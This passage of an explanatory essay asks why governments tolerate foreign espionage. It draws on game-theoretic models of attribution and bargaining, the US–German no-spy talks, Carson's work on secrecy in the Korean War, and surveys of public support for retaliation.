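The arrangement can break down if relations are not valuable enough, or if officers prefer a quick success to years of cautious work. A breakdown is also more likely when the public is ashamed of its own government's spying abroad, because its leader suffers politically whenever foreigners catch one of his officers and so is less willing to let mutual spying continue. A public that admires its spies has the opposite effect, and bin Oslan and Johnson suggest Russia as an example. Traitors inside an intelligence service have mixed effects in the model.

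The draft is less convincing on punishment. Its own formula implies that heavier punishment lowers the Executive's threshold and gives officers less to gain from respecting it. This contradicts the draft's proposal that punishing every spy the Executive detects could rescue an arrangement that would otherwise fail.

The model predicts that friendly states will ignore each other's spying more readily than hostile ones, because they have more to lose. Taylor's figures don't fit this prediction well, since spying on friends had serious consequences more often than spying on adversaries did. But if friendly states are good at settling these matters quietly, most of the evidence for the prediction would be hidden.

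Bin Oslan and Johnson apply the model to Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain aircraft-engine technology from an American company. American investigators lured him to Belgium, and an American court convicted him in 2021. Bin Oslan and Johnson suggest that Xu was too greedy and too careless for Washington to ignore, but that trade with China was too valuable for it to break off relations. Their explanation is plausible, but the case is a weak test of the model, because nobody measured the threshold beforehand and the model could also have explained Xu's quiet release.

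### Why is there no treaty against spying?

If both sides would be better off with less spying, they could simply agree to do less of it. Kapp (2007), in *Spying for Peace*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, gives five reasons why states have not made a treaty to regulate spying for national security in peacetime:

1. Nobody could enforce it. A government that catches no spies can't tell whether its rival has stopped spying or has become better at hiding it. The usual penalties, such as expelling a diplomat, are also too weak to deter cheating.
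2. The shadow of the future would be short. States would have no reason to believe that rivals had suddenly given up an important part of their security, so they would not expect cooperation to last.
3. A state that kept its promise while others cheated would be at a severe disadvantage.
4. Strong states would lose more than weak ones. They can afford to spy all over the world and to check what they learn, while a weak state may be able to watch only its neighbours.
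5. States benefit from some of the spying against them, because a rival that can check their peaceful intentions has less reason to fear them.

Kapp considers the fifth reason the most important, and it is a separate explanation for tolerance. According to the first three, each state might prefer a world with less spying, but none can safely stop first or verify that the others have stopped.

These reasons explain why governments don't promise to stop spying, but governments may still be able to restrain their responses to it. A government can easily see whether a rival has expelled its diplomats, imposed sanctions or cancelled a summit, so it can answer these acts in kind. For example, governments often answer expulsions with expulsions of their own. Mutual restraint is therefore much easier to sustain in punishing spies than in spying.

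Kapp's second reason also relies on a doubtful assumption. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that people can strengthen cooperation by dealing with each other more often and breaking large issues into small steps. Kapp replies that this can't work for espionage, because a state either spies or doesn't. But a state can promise to leave one person, one building or one kind of secret alone. Germany soon obtained such a promise, though it wanted much more.

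### What happened when Germany asked for a promise?

After Snowden's files revealed in 2013 that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's phone, her government asked the United States to agree not to spy on German soil. The two countries were close allies that already shared intelligence, and Washington was embarrassed, so they should have been as well placed as any pair of states to negotiate an end to spying.

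*U.S. and Germany Fail to Reach a Deal on Spying* (New York Times, 2014) reports that the talks soon ran into trouble. President Obama had promised not to monitor Merkel's communications, but not those of other German officials. His national security adviser, Susan Rice, told her German counterpart, Christoph Heusgen, that the United States had no no-spying agreement with any close ally. That included Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with which it shares nearly all its intelligence. She argued that if Germany got such an agreement, other European allies, Japan and South Korea would soon demand the same.

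Rice's argument fits Kapp's fourth reason, since the country with the largest intelligence service had the most to lose from a general ban. It also shows why a deal may be hard to limit to two states. The downside of a promise to Germany depended partly on how many other governments would ask for one.

The two sides disagreed about who had ended the talks. American officials said that they had been ready to sign an agreement on intelligence cooperation, but that Germany walked away in January 2014 because the agreement would not ban spying. Merkel's spokesman said that Washington had proposed a no-spying agreement in 2013 and then failed to follow up. In *The Americans Lied to Us*, published in the Süddeutsche Zeitung in January 2014, Leyendecker and Mascolo (2014) reported that German intelligence officials were bitterly disappointed that Washington refused even to promise not to spy on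 German politicians and officials.

An article for the Belfer Center suggests that the Germans got the idea of a no-spying agreement from an abortive one between the United States and France in 2011. If so, the United States failed to conclude such an agreement with two of its main European allies.

At the White House with Merkel in May 2014, Obama said, "We do not have a blanket no-spy agreement with any country." The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014) reports that Merkel spoke of remaining differences over "proportionality". This suggests she objected to the scale or targets of American spying and could perhaps have accepted some of it.

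Germany then had more success by retaliating. In July 2014 it discovered that the CIA had recruited two agents inside the German government, and it expelled the agency's station chief in Berlin, an unusually harsh step against an ally. ECFR's *Relations with the US on intelligence cooperation and data protection* reports that the CIA afterwards suspended espionage against allied governments in Western Europe. This was at least a temporary concession, which months of talks had failed to produce. The suspension may have had other causes too, including the accumulated damage from Snowden's files. Washington could also have quietly resumed spying, and Berlin would have struggled to find out.

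The affair also bears on the assumption that leaders can't fully control their spies. Officials from the Bush and Obama administrations insisted they hadn't known about the surveillance of Merkel. If that is true, intelligence officers risked an important friendship without the approval of the officials responsible for it.

### Do states really have a bargain?

All of this evidence is also compatible with a simpler explanation, that no bargain exists. Two neighbours might ignore each other's noisy parties because they have an understanding, or because each has separately decided that calling the police isn't worth the trouble, and an outsider couldn't tell which. The fact that every state spies and most victims respond mildly is therefore not evidence that they have agreed to anything, even tacitly.

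Goldsmith's complaints support this objection. He wrote in 2020 that American officials never publicly discussed restraining their own hacking in exchange for restraint by others. He had proposed such a deal in an earlier article for Lawfare, and he would have had little reason to if one already existed. But he was writing about restraint in spying, and governments could still have an understanding about how to respond when they catch spies.

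The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi is ambiguous in the same way. It covered commercial espionage, which Washington accused China of and denied doing itself. Clapper confirmed that it left out ordinary espionage. Perhaps both sides already took mutual spying for granted, or perhaps they knew that neither would give it up and saw no point in discussing it.

If a bargain restrains how states respond to spying, a victim with few spies in the sponsor's territory should retaliate more readily, because it has less to lose if the sponsor responds in kind. Taylor's figures are weakly consistent with this. Exposed spying had serious consequences somewhat more often when the victim was the weaker state, and weaker states presumably have fewer spies abroad. But the gap is small, and Snowden's disclosures affected several weaker states at once.

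Other cases, such as Washington's mild response to Ecuador and El Salvador, count against it. Neither country could have done much harm to American intelligence in return, so fear of retaliation probably does not explain the mildness. Washington may have been protecting a general practice, as Rice was when she worried about setting a precedent, but it is at least as likely that the thefts did too little damage to justify a quarrel.

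Fear of retaliation in kind is a more convincing explanation for restraint where both sides can do serious harm. The best example here is Goldsmith's account of Obama's caution towards Russia, but even there Obama mainly feared further cyberattacks on weakly defended American networks. The safety of American spies was a lesser concern, if it was one at all. A government that fears what its rival can do to it would be restrained in the same way even if it had never spied on anyone.

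## How does secrecy help governments avoid a confrontation?

A government may want to overlook a rival's spying to protect its own spies, trade or networks, but voters and hardliners may demand a response. Secrecy may be part of why governments tolerate espionage, because people can't demand punishment for an operation they have never heard of.

### What can a victim do once it knows?

Suppose a counterintelligence service discovers that somebody has been copying files from the foreign ministry. After investigating, it is nearly certain, or at least strongly suspects, that another government is responsible. The victim's leaders can then say nothing, protest privately or accuse the other government in public.

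If a government finds a spy and says nothing, its public has no reason to be angry and the sponsoring state has nothing to deny. The counterintelligence service can watch the spy, feed him false information or quietly cut off his access, and the sponsor may not realise that anyone has found him. But the sponsor also has no new reason to stop, and the victim's leaders may look weak or dishonest if the story comes out later.

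A private protest lets the sponsor withdraw an officer or drop an operation without appearing to give in to foreign pressure. In the 2005 case over space technology, for example, Moscow quietly asked the Chinese officers to leave. But the sponsor then knows that the victim has caught its spy, and may work out which informant or device gave him away.

A public accusation makes it harder for either side to let the matter drop. The victim's voters will ask what their leaders are doing about it, and the accused government can't back down without embarrassing itself at home. The victim also has to decide how much evidence to release. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, where some experts doubted the US government's claim that North Korea was responsible until the FBI provided more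 evidence. But releasing evidence can also show hackers how investigators caught them.

The alleged Indian assassination plots fit this pattern. India cooperated far more when President Biden raised the American case privately than when Canada's prime minister accused it in public, though the failure of the plot in the United States must also have helped.

### Why did Washington keep quiet about Soviet pilots?

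The political scientist Austin Carson has studied why rivals keep each other's operations secret. His 2018 book *Secret Wars* is about covert military intervention rather than espionage. Its most striking case is the Korean War, which he also examined in a 2015 article, *Facing Off and Saving Face*.

American intelligence agencies concluded in the winter of 1951–52 that a "de facto air war" was under way between United Nations and Soviet forces over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019). John Schuessler gives a higher figure of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel in his review for *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020). According to Soviet records, Soviet forces shot down 1,097 aircraft.

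Washington could have exposed the pilots' role but didn't. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that their role became known in the early 1990s through interviews and Soviet archives. Declassified American documents later showed that US officials had known about it and tried to keep it secret.

Carson thinks both governments were trying to stop a limited war from becoming a much larger one. Shulsky (2019), in *Secret Wars*, identifies two ways secrecy helped. First, it kept hawks among the public from demanding victory whatever the consequences, so both leaderships were free to settle for less. If Americans had known that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, they might well have called for attacks on the Soviet Union. Second, it let each side show the other that it wanted to keep the war limited, Moscow by hiding its pilots and Washington by not exposing them.

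Carson calls this collusion, but he mostly means tacit cooperation, which neither government had to propose to the other. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a theatre. In Carson's version, governments do the dangerous things backstage, where they can see each other but the public can't see them.

*Covert Communication* (2017), by Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo, argues that rivals can understand and believe secret signals, even though these don't expose a leader to the political damage of breaking a public commitment. Their definition of covert action, quoted in *Can you have it both ways?* by Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), requires the sponsor to hide its role from "most audiences", so the target may well know about it. A government that discovers a rival's secret arms shipments learns that the rival cares enough to pay for them but would rather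 avoid an open fight.

Schuessler reports that Carson's theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. That is a good record, although Carson developed the theory and judged the cases himself. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, warns that governments that want secrecy often hide or destroy the records, so the surviving evidence may be unrepresentative. He also points out that some interventions are too large to hide. For example, China couldn't have saved North Korea with a force small enough to stay secret.

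Schuessler has a more fundamental objection. He suspects that rivals kept these wars secret because they could tolerate losing them, and he doesn't expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. If he is right, governments should find it easiest to stay quiet about spying that does them little harm, and may be unwilling to stay quiet when a theft threatens their security.

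### Does this apply to espionage?

The argument about domestic pressure applies well to spying, because it can anger voters just as secret fighting can, and leaders may want to avoid that anger. Japan, for example, publicly condemned China over the clerk's suicide in Shanghai only after the press reported it.

Bin Oslan and Johnson built their model of tolerated spying on Carson's work. In their model, two states keep each other's secrets from the rest of the world, but they do this to protect trade and other cooperation, not to prevent a war.

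The fear of escalation applies less well to espionage. A battle between Soviet and American pilots could plausibly have started a war, but a stolen file rarely could, so governments have less need to hide espionage. Complete secrecy also can't explain the mild responses in Taylor's study, since all of his cases eventually became public, though it may have helped that few of the milder ones got much publicity.

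Spying also differs from secret intervention in a war in what it signals to other governments. A government that intervenes secretly usually expects the other major powers to notice, whereas a spy hopes that nobody will. Spying is therefore not meant as a message, and it communicates nothing until the victim discovers it. After that, both governments can show restraint by keeping quiet.

A victim may also keep quiet for reasons other than restraint. It may want to watch the spy, deceive the spy's employers or protect the informant who exposed the spy. Carson argues that such operational advantages don't explain collusion between wartime rivals very well, but they often explain a victim's silence about espionage. That silence is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than Washington's silence over Korea.

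### When is it rational not to blame anyone?

Edwards and colleagues modeled the victim's choice with game theory. Their "blame game" is about cyberattacks, but they count data theft as an attack, so it covers a lot of espionage. The attacker first decides whether to attack. If it does, it gains G and the victim loses L. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly.

An attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can retaliate or because the exposure would be damaging. A victim is "knowledgeable" if it can attribute the attack convincingly and tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. The victim's choice then has these consequences, on top of the loss L:

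| Victim's choice | If the attacker is vulnerable | If the attacker is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Victim gains g and attacker loses l | Victim pays c if knowledgeable, C if not |
| Don't blame | Victim pays N if knowledgeable, n if not | Victim pays N if knowledgeable, n if not |

N is at least as large as n, because people are angrier with a government that does nothing when it knows who did it. C is at least as large as c, because a government that blames someone on thin evidence damages its reputation more than one that has strong evidence.

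In Edwards and colleagues' model, a knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, the victim tolerates the attack when doing nothing would hurt it less than making an accusation it can't back up. Edwards and colleagues think this is why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility it was building. Syria probably knew Israel was responsible, but it had no good way to respond and would have looked weak if it had complained.

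A victim that isn't knowledgeable has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming the attacker is worth vg − (1 − v)C on average, while not blaming it costs n. Blame therefore pays if:

v > (C − n)/(g + C)

The conclusion of the article prints a different formula, but this is the one that follows from the payoffs.

Secrecy matters here because publicity can give a government much more reason to accuse the attacker, even when the evidence hasn't changed. In an invented example where C = 6, g = 4 and n = 1, the victim should blame the attacker only if it thinks the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is above 0.5. If a newspaper breaks the story and public outcry raises n to 4, that threshold falls to 0.2.

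Public pressure can have the same effect on a knowledgeable victim by raising N above c. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Washington blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic Party in 2016, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would work on Moscow. Nobody measured N or c in this case or Syria's, so the model's account of both is plausible but untested.

An attacker that isn't vulnerable should always attack. A vulnerable attacker's choice depends on what it expects the victim to do. If the victim is sure enough to blame it, the attacker should attack only if G > l. If the victim isn't that sure, it has to estimate k, the probability that the victim is knowledgeable, and should attack if k < G/l. With G = 3 and l = 6, the attacker should attack if it thinks the victim is less than 50% likely to be knowledgeable.

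The model leaves out two things that matter for espionage. The victim can't protest privately, so it must either accuse the attacker publicly or do nothing. The two countries also have no trade or cooperation to lose, so a victim that can hurt the attacker always gains by blaming it. As a result, a well-informed victim tolerates an attack only when it can't hurt the attacker. This supports the rival explanation, that victims have no better option, at least as much as it supports the secrecy explanation. Secrecy makes it easier for the victim to do nothing, but the victim wants to do nothing because it has no good way to respond.

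### Do people want less retaliation for secret attacks?

These arguments assume that the public pushes leaders to retaliate. Researchers have tested this assumption with surveys, most of which asked Americans about hypothetical attacks rather than about spying.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied whether an attack was digital or physical, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit, and when it attributed the attack. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and depended most on how covert the attack was. People were less keen to retaliate against both digital and physical attacks when the government took a long time to discover them or wasn't sure who was behind them.

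In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler reached a similar result with 2,025 American respondents, who chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which the government might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States or 40% certain that Britain had. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave the benefit of the doubt to allies more often than to rivals. Uncertainty therefore seems to help least between rivals, where a confrontation would be most dangerous.

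*American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports on a poll of 2,500 Americans taken shortly after the breach. It found that 42% preferred offensive retaliation, digital or physical, for the SolarWinds espionage. More than two thirds preferred it in an imaginary case in which Russia backed an in-person attack that stole large amounts of personal data. The gap of about 25 percentage points is between a real case and an imaginary one, and calling a theft an "attack" may have made people angrier.

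The headline result also makes the public seem more forgiving than it was, since another 42% preferred sanctions, 9% wanted only a public denunciation, and just 6% opposed any response. The breakdown by sex doesn't match the total. It puts support for offensive retaliation at 59% among men and 40% among women, which would average about half in an evenly divided sample.

The poll does give weak evidence that publicity matters. Among people who had seen at least some news about the breach, 39% wanted to hit back with a cyberattack, compared with 27% of those who had seen less. This could be because news coverage creates pressure to retaliate, or because people who already favoured retaliation followed the story more closely.

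But a government can't rely on doubt to protect a suspected sponsor. Pischedda and colleagues argue that anger makes people in the target country more certain about who is to blame, even when the evidence is limited. They asked 402 people about a terrorist attack on either their own country or another one, and the results gave the argument some support. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* makes a related point, that citizens who don't know who is responsible for a cyberattack tend to blame familiar enemies. If so, voters may already have decided who is responsible even if their government declines to name a culprit.

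Everyone in these surveys knew that an attack had happened, so the surveys tested the effect of uncertainty rather than silence. Silence should reduce public pressure much more, as long as it lasts.

### Why do governments now accuse each other in public?

Since 2014 the United States has often publicly accused other states of hacking. That year it indicted Chinese military officers for hacking American companies and blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony. It blamed Russia for the Democratic Party hack in 2016, and joined allies in criticising China over the Microsoft breach in 2021. But it has been selective. Edwards and colleagues observed in 2017 that the theft of millions of government personnel records had brought no public retaliation against China.

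Governments may hope that publicly accusing an attacker will deter the next attack, rally allies or satisfy voters. It is unclear how often this works. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff argues that more public attribution isn't always better and that its risks are often poorly understood. He recommends that governments keep a consistent goal and judge the possible harm case by case.

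Getting better at identifying attackers may not help a victim. In the blame game it rarely does, because knowing who attacked doesn't give the victim a way to hurt them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) presents a more optimistic model, in which some improvements strengthen deterrence. Others weaken it, including detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute and insisting on too much certainty.

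If tolerance depended heavily on secrecy, this publicity would probably have damaged relations. Taylor's figures show little sign of that, since serious consequences became less common after 2015 while Washington kept making accusations. Many other things changed too and could explain the decline, but it suggests that governments can accuse each other publicly and still tolerate espionage.

Indictments may help governments avoid a confrontation. They let a government show voters that it is punishing someone, but they target individual hackers, who are usually out of reach, rather than the sponsoring state's economy. Edwards and colleagues suggest that charging individuals may have been Washington's best available response to China, even if the charges had little effect on the hackers or their government.

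### Does quiet handling require deniability?

Governments often deny covert operations even when nobody believes the denial. In *Grey Is the New Black* (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue that plausible deniability was doubtful even in its supposed heyday and is less credible now. They think leaders have embraced "implausible deniability" because they can exploit the ambiguity it creates. Like Carson, they write about covert action rather than espionage.

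Even an unconvincing denial can be useful, because knowing about an act is different from acknowledging it. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that unacknowledged acts can't count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. A state that refuses to acknowledge an operation also avoids openly challenging the victim. If Moscow had announced that its pilots were shooting down Americans, Washington could hardly have kept quiet.

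But denial doesn't seem to calm the public once it knows about an operation. Pischedda and Cheon asked Americans about an imaginary explosion at a NATO base. Whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility made no significant difference to respondents' support for an airstrike or a war. Taylor's figures on denial are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence.

Keeping an operation quiet therefore requires that the sponsor not boast and the victim not complain publicly, but the victim doesn't have to believe the sponsor's story. The American government knew about the Soviet pilots throughout, and secrecy still helped the two governments avoid a confrontation.

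Secrecy carries political risks for elected leaders. Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, says that a leader who responds to a threat in secret may look passive, and may be accused of undermining democratic controls if the secret gets out. Carson replies that a president can brief legislators privately, so that the more hawkish ones know he is doing something. This would reassure the people most likely to attack him, but more people would then be able to leak the secret.

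Other people can also expose an operation that two governments both want to keep quiet. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media and private intelligence firms among the reasons that covert operations now come to light more often. Bellingcat, a group of private researchers, apparently unmasked the Russian agents who poisoned Sergei Skripal, and British officials reportedly learned of several of its discoveries only shortly before the public did. The same can happen with espionage. Neither Washington nor Brasília chose to reveal that the NSA was monitoring Dilma Rousseff, but once Snowden's files made it public, she had to respond in front of her voters.

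## In theory, does knowing more about a rival make war less likely?

Kapp thought states have no treaty against spying mainly because they benefit when a rival can check that their intentions are peaceful. If so, a government might tolerate foreign spies because a well-informed rival is less likely to attack it. Political scientists and economists have studied this idea with mathematical models. In these models, better information often prevents war, but a spy's report can also cause one.

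### Why would two rational governments fight?

Fighting harms both sides, so whatever a war's outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops governments from reaching such a deal.

Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1 that they could divide. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost A c_A and B c_B. A then expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. If x is A's share in a peaceful deal, both prefer the deal to war when:

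p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Both costs are positive, so some deal always meets this condition. The result assumes that governments don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it.

They may still fail to find the deal, because each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't. But ignorance alone can't explain a war, since A could ask B what it would fight over. Fearon argues that B has an incentive to lie. If B can get better terms by claiming that it is ready to fight, it will claim this whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914, for example, Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from Russia, and Russian warnings then had little effect on German leaders.

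B could make its claim more believable by doing something that a less determined government would avoid, such as mobilising its army. But such steps can make war more likely. B may also prefer not to prove its strength, because the proof could help A prepare for war. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models a strong state that hides its strength in a crisis so that it can surprise its opponent if they fight.

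Spies could help here. An agent inside B's defence ministry could tell A things that B would never admit, or that A wouldn't believe if B said them. B could still feed the agent false documents, but that is harder than telling an ambassador to bluff.

### When does good intelligence prevent a war?

An original example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A and B are again disputing a prize worth 1. A would win a war half the time and lose 0.1 in the fighting either way, so it expects 0.4 from a war. B would lose 0.05 in the fighting if it is "tough" and 0.30 if it is "weak", and only B knows which it is. The labels refer only to these losses, and both types are equally likely to win.

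A makes one demand, which B either accepts or answers with war. A tough B expects 0.45 from a war, so it will let A have up to 0.55. A weak B expects only 0.20, so it will let A have up to 0.80. A therefore has two sensible choices:

- **Play safe and demand 0.55.** B accepts whether it is tough or weak, and A gets 0.55.
- **Gamble and demand 0.80.** A weak B accepts, but a tough B fights, which leaves A with 0.4 on average.

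If q is the probability that B is tough, the gamble is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.8 − 0.4q. This is more than 0.55 if q is below 0.625.

Suppose q is 0.4. The gamble is then worth 0.64, so A demands 0.80 and war follows 40% of the time. A knowingly accepts that risk for the chance of a bigger share, so the war doesn't result from a miscalculation. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this a risk-reward trade-off in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory.

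If A now has a spy who always finds out whether B is tough, A demands 0.55 from a tough B and 0.80 from a weak one. The two never go to war, and A's average payoff rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

B gains nothing from A's spying. A tough B gets 0.45 whether it fights or accepts, and a weak B gets 0.20 with or without the spy. Avoiding war saves the two states 0.06 on average, and A gets all of it. Both would benefit only if B also spied on A and had the same advantage in other disputes where B made the demand. The example is unfavorable to B because A makes a single final offer. If B could make a counteroffer, it might keep some of the gain.

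### How can fairly good intelligence cause a war?

If B is tough with probability 0.7, the gamble is worth only 0.52. A therefore plays safe, and there is no war even without spying.

Suppose A has a spy who is right 80% of the time, whichever type B is. He will report that B is weak 38% of the time, made up of the 24% of cases in which B is weak and he is right, and the 14% in which B is tough and he is wrong. After such a report, A thinks the chance that B is tough is 0.14/0.38, or about 37%. That is low enough to make the gamble worthwhile, so A demands 0.80. War follows whenever the spy has mistaken a tough B for a weak one, which happens 14% of the time.

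A still benefits from the spy, because its average payoff rises from 0.55 to about 0.59. B is worse off if it is weak. Without the spy, it kept 0.45 because A feared it might be tough, but with the spy it usually keeps only 0.20.

The effect of a spy therefore depends both on how accurate he is and on what A would have done without him:

| How often the spy is right | Risk of war if B is tough with probability 0.4 | Risk of war if B is tough with probability 0.7 |
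|---|---|---|
| No spy | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 80% | 8% | 14% |
| 95% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If A would have gambled without a spy, having one can only reduce the risk of war. If A would have been cautious, a spy has no effect unless he is right at least about 58% of the time. At that threshold, A starts to act on his reports, and the risk jumps from zero to about 29%. Greater accuracy then brings it back down.

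*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) finds a related problem when A is unsure about the balance of strength instead of B's costs. In the model, A begins by treating every probability of victory as equally likely. It then receives one piece of good or bad news, which might come from a skirmish, someone else's war or espionage. Either kind of news makes A less uncertain. But if the two sides' costs of war add up to less than a quarter of the prize, bad news makes war more likely. A lowers its demand, but not by enough to offset the greater chance that B is strong.

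A single report can make war more likely even when having a spy makes it less likely overall. If the costs add up to 0.2, then under Fey's formulas the risk of war is 80% without any news, 84% after bad news and about 67% after good news. Good and bad news are equally likely, so having a spy lowers the average risk to about 76%. Fey also shows that, for some values, a long series of reports will almost certainly raise the risk, although the risk must eventually disappear as A's uncertainty does.

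A government might choose to spy even knowing this. In a model Arena and Wolford published in 2012, as Fey describes it, a government decides how much to invest in weapons and in intelligence, then receives a noisy report on its opponent's strength. Investing more in intelligence makes the report more accurate. They show that a rational government may choose a level of spying that could produce a report that makes war more likely than if it had not spied. The worked example suggests why, since A wants the best result for itself and peace is only part of that.

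### Does it matter what the spy finds out?

The wars in the worked example happen because A can make a final demand. If a mediator proposed an even split, A and both types of B would prefer it to war. A might still refuse to use a mediator, since it expects to gain more by gambling when B is probably weak.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay consider every bargaining procedure in which either state can reject a deal and fight. If the states are unsure only about each other's costs of war, some of these procedures can guarantee peace. Such a procedure must give a state the same payoff whatever its secret costs are, because a state that could get more by misstating its costs would do so.

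Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only B knows which. A strong B would win a war 80% of the time and a weak B 20% of the time, and war would do each side damage worth 0.05 of the prize. A strong B expects 0.75 from fighting and won't accept less. To guarantee peace, a deal must also give 0.75 to a weak B, because it could pretend to be strong. That leaves A with 0.25, and A would rather fight because it expects 0.45 from a war. If the damage to each side were 0.3 instead, a strong B would accept half the prize, and so would A.

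Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when the losses from war are small enough, uncertainty about strength creates some risk of war under every bargaining procedure in which agreements are voluntary, though subsidies from a third country could prevent it. Baliga and Sjöström explain that a strong state can get a larger share only by risking war, because otherwise every weak state would claim to be strong.

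Intelligence about a rival's strength therefore seems more valuable for peace than intelligence about its willingness to fight, since no negotiating procedure can fully replace intelligence about strength. This is clearest when both sides expect to win. In one of Fearon's examples, two states dispute $100 and war would cost each $20. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of the money can satisfy both. If they shared what they knew, two rational governments should reach the same estimate of their chances and see that a deal was possible.

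But spying doesn't make governments share what they know. If only one side has good spies, its view can become much more accurate than its rival's. In 1904, for example, Japan's superior intelligence helped it plan an attack on Russia, whose leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan wouldn't dare to fight. Sharing such knowledge is dangerous because it reveals the plan as well as its chance of success.

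These models also cover only informing espionage. Transferring espionage, such as stealing a weapon design, changes the balance of strength itself. The thief could then demand more, and the victim might have reason to act before the thief can use the design.

### What if the spy discovers a new weapon?

A government may worry more about how strong its rival will be in ten years than about how strong it is today. A rising state might like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could make it keep that promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and Baliga and Sjöström note that it can lead to war even when neither side has any secrets. Better intelligence can't solve this problem, and it may alert a government to a threat it would otherwise have missed.

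A second original example shows both possibilities. B may have a secret weapons programme, and A would lose 0.6 if the programme succeeded. A can reliably prevent this by attacking, but it then loses 0.15 whether or not the programme exists. If A believes the probability of a programme is r, it loses 0.6r on average by waiting. It therefore attacks if 0.6r > 0.15, or r > 0.25.

Suppose r is 0.3. Without intelligence, A always attacks, and 70% of the time the country it attacks has no programme. With a perfect spy, A attacks only when it finds a programme, which is 30% of the time. If r is 0.2, A never attacks without intelligence, but with a perfect spy it finds a programme and attacks 20% of the time.

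The spy helps A in both cases, but he helps an innocent B only if A would otherwise have attacked on suspicion alone. In that case, B badly needs A's spies to do their job well.

This example leaves out B's ability to respond. If B knew that A would discover and destroy any programme, it would have no reason to start one, and A would never need to attack.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) build this response into a model of a stronger state and a weaker one that might arm. New weapons take time to affect the balance of power, which gives the stronger state a window for a preventive attack, as a reply to them on the Duck of Minerva blog explains. If the stronger state can see perfectly whether its rival is arming, the threat of attack deters the rival and there is no war. If it might miss the programme, the rival is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once it is too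 late to stop them. The stronger state may then attack without conclusive evidence.

According to an earlier abstract of *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, which Monteiro posted on his website, preventive war over such a programme requires uncertainty about whether the weaker state has decided to arm. So in the worked example, perfect intelligence that B knew about would prevent all attacks, whether r had been 0.2 or 0.3.

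That is the strongest theoretical case for spying as a source of peace, but it holds only if A finds the programme early enough to act, an attack would hurt B enough for the threat of one to deter it, and B can avoid becoming a threat. B could meet the last condition by deciding not to build a bomb, but it can hardly decide not to let its economy grow. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, the kind of shift that intelligence could help prevent.

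### What if the spies might be wrong?

Real intelligence is never perfect. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a stronger country whose spies give the right answer with a probability that both sides know. The weaker country can prove its innocence by opening its facilities to inspectors. But inspections harm the weaker country, and one type of government would rather be attacked than allow them. Saddam Hussein may have been in that position in 2003, since admitting that he had no banned weapons would have made him look weak at home and to his neighbours.

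Jelnov and colleagues find that accurate intelligence makes the stronger country less eager to attack, even after its spies report a bomb. To see why, suppose in the second worked example that B refuses inspections and A's spies are right 80% of the time. Neither always building a bomb nor never building one can last as a pattern, because A would always attack in the first case and never attack in the second. With spies this accurate, B may settle on building a bomb just often enough that a report of one leaves A undecided about attacking. A is undecided when it thinks the report has a 25% chance of being true, which happens if B builds a bomb one time in 13.

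Programmes are then so rare that three alarms in four are false, and A will sometimes ignore an alarm. If the spies were right 95% of the time, B would build a bomb only one time in 58. Three alarms in four would still be false, but there would be far fewer alarms.

Poor intelligence makes both countries bolder. If A's spies were right only 60% of the time, B might build a bomb a third of the time. Even after a report of no bomb, A would then think there was a 25% chance of one. This can lead to what Jelnov and colleagues call a tragic outcome, in which the weaker country has no bomb and the spies correctly report this, but the stronger country attacks anyway because it doesn't trust them enough.

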